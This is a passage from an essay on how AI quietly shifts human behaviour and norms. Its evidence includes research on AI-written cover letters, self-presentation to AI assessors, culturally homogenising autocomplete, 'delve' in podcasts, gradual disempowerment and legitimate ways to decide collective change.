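Something similar happened on Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short jobs. *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) explains that a tailored letter used to be informative because writing one took effort, so a worker who sent one was probably interested in the job and suited to it. In April 2023, the site gave subscribers to its more expensive plans a tool that wrote a tailored letter in one click. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied about 5 million letters from before and after the launch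 and found that the correlation between how well a letter matched the job and whether the employer got in touch fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the tool, presumably because employers couldn't tell them from the generated ones. Workers who still wrote careful letters themselves lost much of the benefit, though they had never agreed to the change.

But unlike in the table, it isn't clear that everyone ended up worse off. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or wages. The workers whose letters had been least tailored improved most with the tool, and some of them may have been good at the job but bad at describing it. Employers began to rely more on workers' past records on the site, which probably helps established workers and makes it harder for newcomers to get started. If so, the change left newcomers worse off without anyone deciding that it should.

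### Adapting to what people think AI wants

The workers on Freelancer.com chose to click a button, but people also change their behaviour simply because they believe that AI is assessing them. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with 13,342 participants. In most of them, people applied, or imagined applying, for a job, a college place or a research panel after learning whether an AI system or a person would assess them. Those who expected AI presented themselves as more analytical and less intuitive.

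In one study, participants rated on a seven-point scale how analytically they approached tasks. The average was 5.42 when nobody was assessing them, 5.60 when a person was, and 5.85 when AI was. If an employer had accepted only people who scored above 6, 27% of the participants would have got through with an AI assessor but not with a human one. In another study, participants ranked eight of their own qualities to get into a paid research pool, so their answers had real consequences. They again ranked the analytical qualities higher when an algorithm was assessing them.

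The differences are mostly small, and all 12 studies come from the same team. Other researchers don't seem to have published a replication yet. The most useful result may be that the effect disappeared when participants first had to write down why their beliefs about the algorithm might be wrong. They had been adapting to a guess about AI, much as the blind job seekers did, and no employer had asked them to be analytical.

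In the University of St.Gallen's *Artificial intelligence assessment changes human behaviour*, Emanuel de Bellis, one of the researchers, says that "we become what we believe AI wants to see." The studies don't show this, because they measured how people described themselves for a few minutes. Nobody knows whether applicants who call themselves analytical often enough start to value intuition less.

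### Pizza, Christmas and "delve"

AI can also change how people write while they think it is only saving them time. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) describes an experiment in which 60 Indians and 58 Americans wrote in English about their favourite food, celebrity and festival, and wrote an email asking a boss for leave. A randomly chosen group in each country saw suggestions from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, as they typed. The most common suggestions included pizza and sushi for food, and Christmas for festivals.

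When participants wrote with AI, about half of the text in the Indians' essays came from suggestions, compared with 42% for the Americans. The Indians' writing became more American, and they sometimes described their own food and festivals as an outsider might. They did more of the adapting, yet each suggestion they accepted saved them less time than it saved the Americans, and they had to correct suggestions more often.

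The study was small, with 24 Indians writing without AI, but a later experiment had a similar result. *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (2026) compared people in Japan and the United States and found that AI drafts changed their style most when the AI and the user were culturally mismatched.

A similar analysis of six million Reddit comments had suggested that conservatives began to sound more alike after ChatGPT appeared. The researcher who reported this effect withdrew it in a reanalysis, *Asymmetric Discourse Homogenization on Reddit Was a Text-Length Artifact* (2026). Liu and Shu (2026) explain in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* that the software rated longer comments as more similar to each other, whatever they said. Conservatives' comments had been getting shorter until 2022 and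 then stopped, which looked like a sudden move towards sameness. The two political camps did grow more alike, but before ChatGPT appeared. Agarwal and colleagues also used a similarity score, but the essays they compared were all about the same length, so this problem probably affects their result much less.

Speech is a better place to look for AI's influence on people's own language, because nobody can paste a chatbot's sentence into an unscripted conversation. Early versions of ChatGPT used "delve" unusually often. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) analysed 824,634 unscripted podcast episodes. They estimated how often speakers would have said "delve" without ChatGPT from words that had followed similar trends but that ChatGPT didn't overuse. Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release,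 speakers on science and technology podcasts said "delve" about 44% more often than that estimate.

They also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". When participants later described new pictures aloud, they used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the other word 23%. Only 3% had noticed anything about its vocabulary. This test came after three minutes of other tasks, so the habit may not have lasted.

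*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025) found a weaker pattern in 22.1 million words from podcasts. Of 20 words that AI favours, 14 became more common, but only five of those increases were statistically significant, and "delve" wasn't one of them. "Crucial" and "realm" became significantly rarer. As a group, the 20 words still became more common, while their synonyms barely changed.

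"Delve" then became less common. In the latest recordings that Yakura and colleagues studied, it was 15% below its expected level in science and technology podcasts. OpenAI's newer models use it less, and speakers seem to have started avoiding it once it became known as a sign of AI writing. "Boast" and "meticulous", which attracted less attention, stayed more common. Hearing "delve" a little more or less often harms nobody. But people picked up the habit without noticing and seem to have dropped it once they noticed, so undoing an unplanned change may depend on somebody measuring it.

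### Getting used to less

People who dismiss worries about technology often say that we will adapt. The psychologist Peter Kahn agrees, but argues in *Technological Nature* (2011) that adapting isn't the same as doing well. If someone put us all in prison for life, most of us would adapt, perhaps by getting fatter and shutting down emotionally. People who live by a motorway stop noticing the noise, though it may still be straining their bodies.

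Kahn's research suggests that technological substitutes for nature, such as a screen showing a view in place of a window, are better than no nature but worse than the real thing. Children who grow up with the substitute have nothing to compare it with, so they take it as normal, and their own children start from an even lower point. Winner's reverse adaptation could become permanent this way, because after a generation nobody would remember the ends people had before.

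People wouldn't notice much of what they lost. Kahn distinguishes direct harms, such as an injury, from harms of unfulfilled flourishing, in which people go without something good they could have had. A man who never heard music as a child may sincerely say he doesn't care for it. Likewise, someone who starts looking for work when AI writes every cover letter won't miss the chance an unknown applicant once had to get an interview by writing a good one.

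It is hard to say which losses count. In one of Kahn's examples, a town builds a short path to a river pool that people used to reach only by scrambling over rocks for hours. Kahn thinks the path harms everyone, even those who don't realise it, because they lose the experience of leaving the town behind. But parents with small children can now swim there. Kahn also thinks our growing reliance on aids such as glasses is slowly harming the species, though few people who wear glasses would agree. Baselines can also rise. Parents two centuries ago took as normal a number of child deaths that would horrify most parents today.

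Kahn's argument therefore shows only that a generation's contentment with AI would be weak evidence that it has lost nothing, not that AI is making life worse. Unlike Joan, who could remember her lunch club, that generation might have no memory of what was lost.

### When institutions need people less

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and co-authors, 2025) argues that governments and companies look after people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. Each institution that relies on AI to do more of this work may be acting sensibly, but together they will need people less and may come to serve them less, even if no AI system seizes power.

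For example, a town that gets most of its money from taxes on wages has a reason to keep its residents healthy and educated, even if the councillors don't care about them. If a data centre later pays most of the town's taxes, the council may worry more about the data centre's electricity supply than about the schools.

The main objection to this argument is that the residents can still vote the council out. Institutions already look after many people they don't need economically, such as pensioners, because those people vote and others care about them. Kulveit and co-authors would answer that economic and political power affect each other. If the data centre's owner can threaten to leave, or pay for the local news, the residents' votes may protect them less than they expect. Nobody knows how much less, because no society has yet run mostly without human work.

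People might also fail to stop such a change when they could. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models AI systems that compete to spread. A system uses some of its resources when it helps people, so helpful systems last only if people reward them specifically, for instance by repairing them first after a failure. Finding out which systems deserve this takes effort, but everyone benefits from the results, so each person is tempted to leave the checking to others. This is the same problem the applicants have. The rewards also become less effective as AI systems become able to repair themselves. Regulators could do the checking for everyone, which seems easier to arrange than getting millions of individuals to do it.

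### An AI that makes people behave well

An AI system that makes people behave better could even cause cooperation to decline. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) describes a model in which people meet in random pairs and either cooperate or cheat. In its illustrative example, two cooperators get 3 each and two cheats get 1 each. Someone who cheats a cooperator gets 5, and the cooperator gets nothing.

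Some of the people are selfish and always cheat if they can. The rest are conditional cooperators, who get satisfaction worth another 3 when both sides cooperate, so they will cooperate if they think the other person is at least 50% likely to do the same. Nobody can see which type anyone else is. If only 40% of the population are conditional cooperators, they can't expect enough cooperation, so everyone cheats and gets 1.

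Now suppose everyone sends an AI agent to act for them, and the other side can see which kind it is. One kind does whatever its user wants. The other, which Ao and Wu call moral AI, can't cheat. A conditional cooperator who picks the moral agent gives up any defence against cheats, but other conditional cooperators can safely cooperate with her. By Ao and Wu's formulas, 70% of conditional cooperators and no selfish people would pick the moral agent. Leaving satisfaction aside, conditional cooperators would then get about 1.3 on average. Selfish people would get 2.1, because they can exploit anyone with a moral agent.

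Both groups are better off than before, so nobody has a reason to object. But the model also assumes that whichever type gets the higher payoff becomes more common over time. Conditional cooperators get less, so their share falls from 40% towards one in six. At that point, nobody wants a moral agent, because too few people would return its cooperation. Everyone cheats and gets a payoff of 1 again, but the population has lost more than half of its cooperators.

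The cooperative people become rarer even though no individual's values weaken at any stage, so asking each person whether AI had changed them would miss the whole decline.

This argument describes what could happen and isn't evidence that it is happening. It leaves out reputation, punishment, and the parents and teachers who pass on values that don't benefit the people who hold them. It also assumes that people must deal with whomever they meet. When Ao and Wu let people refuse, one possible outcome is that everyone picks the moral agent and turns away anyone without one, so the selfish gain nothing from their selfishness. Other outcomes still favour the selfish, so a right to refuse may not work unless enough people use it in the same way.

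### Norms have always moved

Philosophers who study technology and moral change would say that these arguments are too quick to treat change as loss. Tsjalling Swierstra writes about technomoral change, in which technologies and moral norms shape each other. The contraceptive pill, for example, made it much easier to have sex without risking pregnancy, and many societies became more tolerant of sex outside marriage. Nobody drew up the new norms in advance. Some people in 1950 would have called them a moral collapse, but many who grew up with them think they made women freer.

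John Danaher and Henrik Sætra have described several ways in which technology changes norms. It can give people new options, as the pill did, and it can change their relationships or what they notice. For example, cheap cameras have shown people how farm animals live, which has led some to stop eating meat. If norms have always changed like this, anyone who complains that AI is changing them again should explain what is wrong with the new ones.

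That is a fair demand, and a good answer to anyone alarmed by "delve". But it doesn't help the applicants. They still care about what they cared about at the start, and by those standards they are worse off, so nobody has to choose between old norms and new ones to judge the change. The pill is also weaker evidence than it seems that unplanned changes turn out well, because we judge it partly by norms it helped to create, just as Owen judges his evenings by the values his feed gave him.

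The history of the pill shows that preventing every change nobody voted for would be a mistake, because doing so would lock in whatever values a society happened to have. Nobody planned the new norms that followed the pill, but legislatures, courts and churches argued about it for years, and people who disliked it could refuse to take it.

### What could make a collective change legitimate?

Applicants can't solve this problem individually, since anyone who stops using AI while the others continue gets −3. A rule against AI would make them all better off, but employers can't tell who is breaking it. Employers could instead replace letters with a short supervised task. This would help some people and hurt others, so applicants should have a say, including weak writers who like the tool and newcomers with no record. Applicants on Freelancer.com had no chance to object in advance, because the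 company launched its tool without announcing it.

Public deliberation can give people that chance, but a vote alone may not be enough, since an industry can pay for one side's campaign, as car dealers did in Cincinnati. A citizens' assembly, in which randomly chosen residents hear from all sides before making a recommendation, is harder for one industry to dominate. It is also slow and expensive, so it makes sense only for changes that people can't easily avoid or undo, not for the spread of a word like "delve".

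A trial can show people what they are deciding about, but it has to be large enough to include the effects they have on each other. Suppose researchers gave AI to one in ten of the applicants in the invented example. Users would get about 1.7 and the others about −0.3, so the researchers would conclude that AI helps its users by 2. They would miss that everyone loses when everyone has it. To detect that loss, they would have to compare whole job markets, some with AI letters and some without.

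A school district that wants AI to mark essays could introduce it in half of its schools for two years and leave the others as they are. Before starting, the district should write down what it wants pupils to be able to do, because by the end teachers may have come to value whatever the software marks highly. Teachers from the schools without AI marking could then mark a sample of essays from both groups without knowing which was which. The trial would still miss effects that take a generation to appear.

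The district should also set a date on which the AI marking stops unless the public agrees to continue it. Otherwise opponents would have to remove a system that everyone had already organised their work around. The harder a change is to reverse, the more agreement there should be before it starts. An employer can start asking for letters again next week, but a district whose teachers have all forgotten how to mark essays can't go back without retraining them.

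Protected alternatives make it easier to go back. If a few schools keep human marking permanently, some teachers will keep the skill and later generations will have something to compare AI marking with, which partly answers Kahn's worry about falling baselines. The town in Kahn's example could likewise build its path but leave another stretch of the river wild. But an alternative isn't protected if the people who choose it are punished like the lone holdout. Universities would have to treat pupils from both kinds of school fairly, and the district would have to pay for the slower marking.

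These measures work best when one public can decide for the people affected, but AI often affects people in many countries. No parliament has authority over English, and Indian writers have no vote on how an American company designs its autocomplete. Until some international body can represent them, the company can at least test its suggestions with Indian writers before launch and offer a setting for Indian English. This may not be difficult, since Agarwal and colleagues found that the model didn't start with Indian suggestions but gave them once the text had an Indian context.
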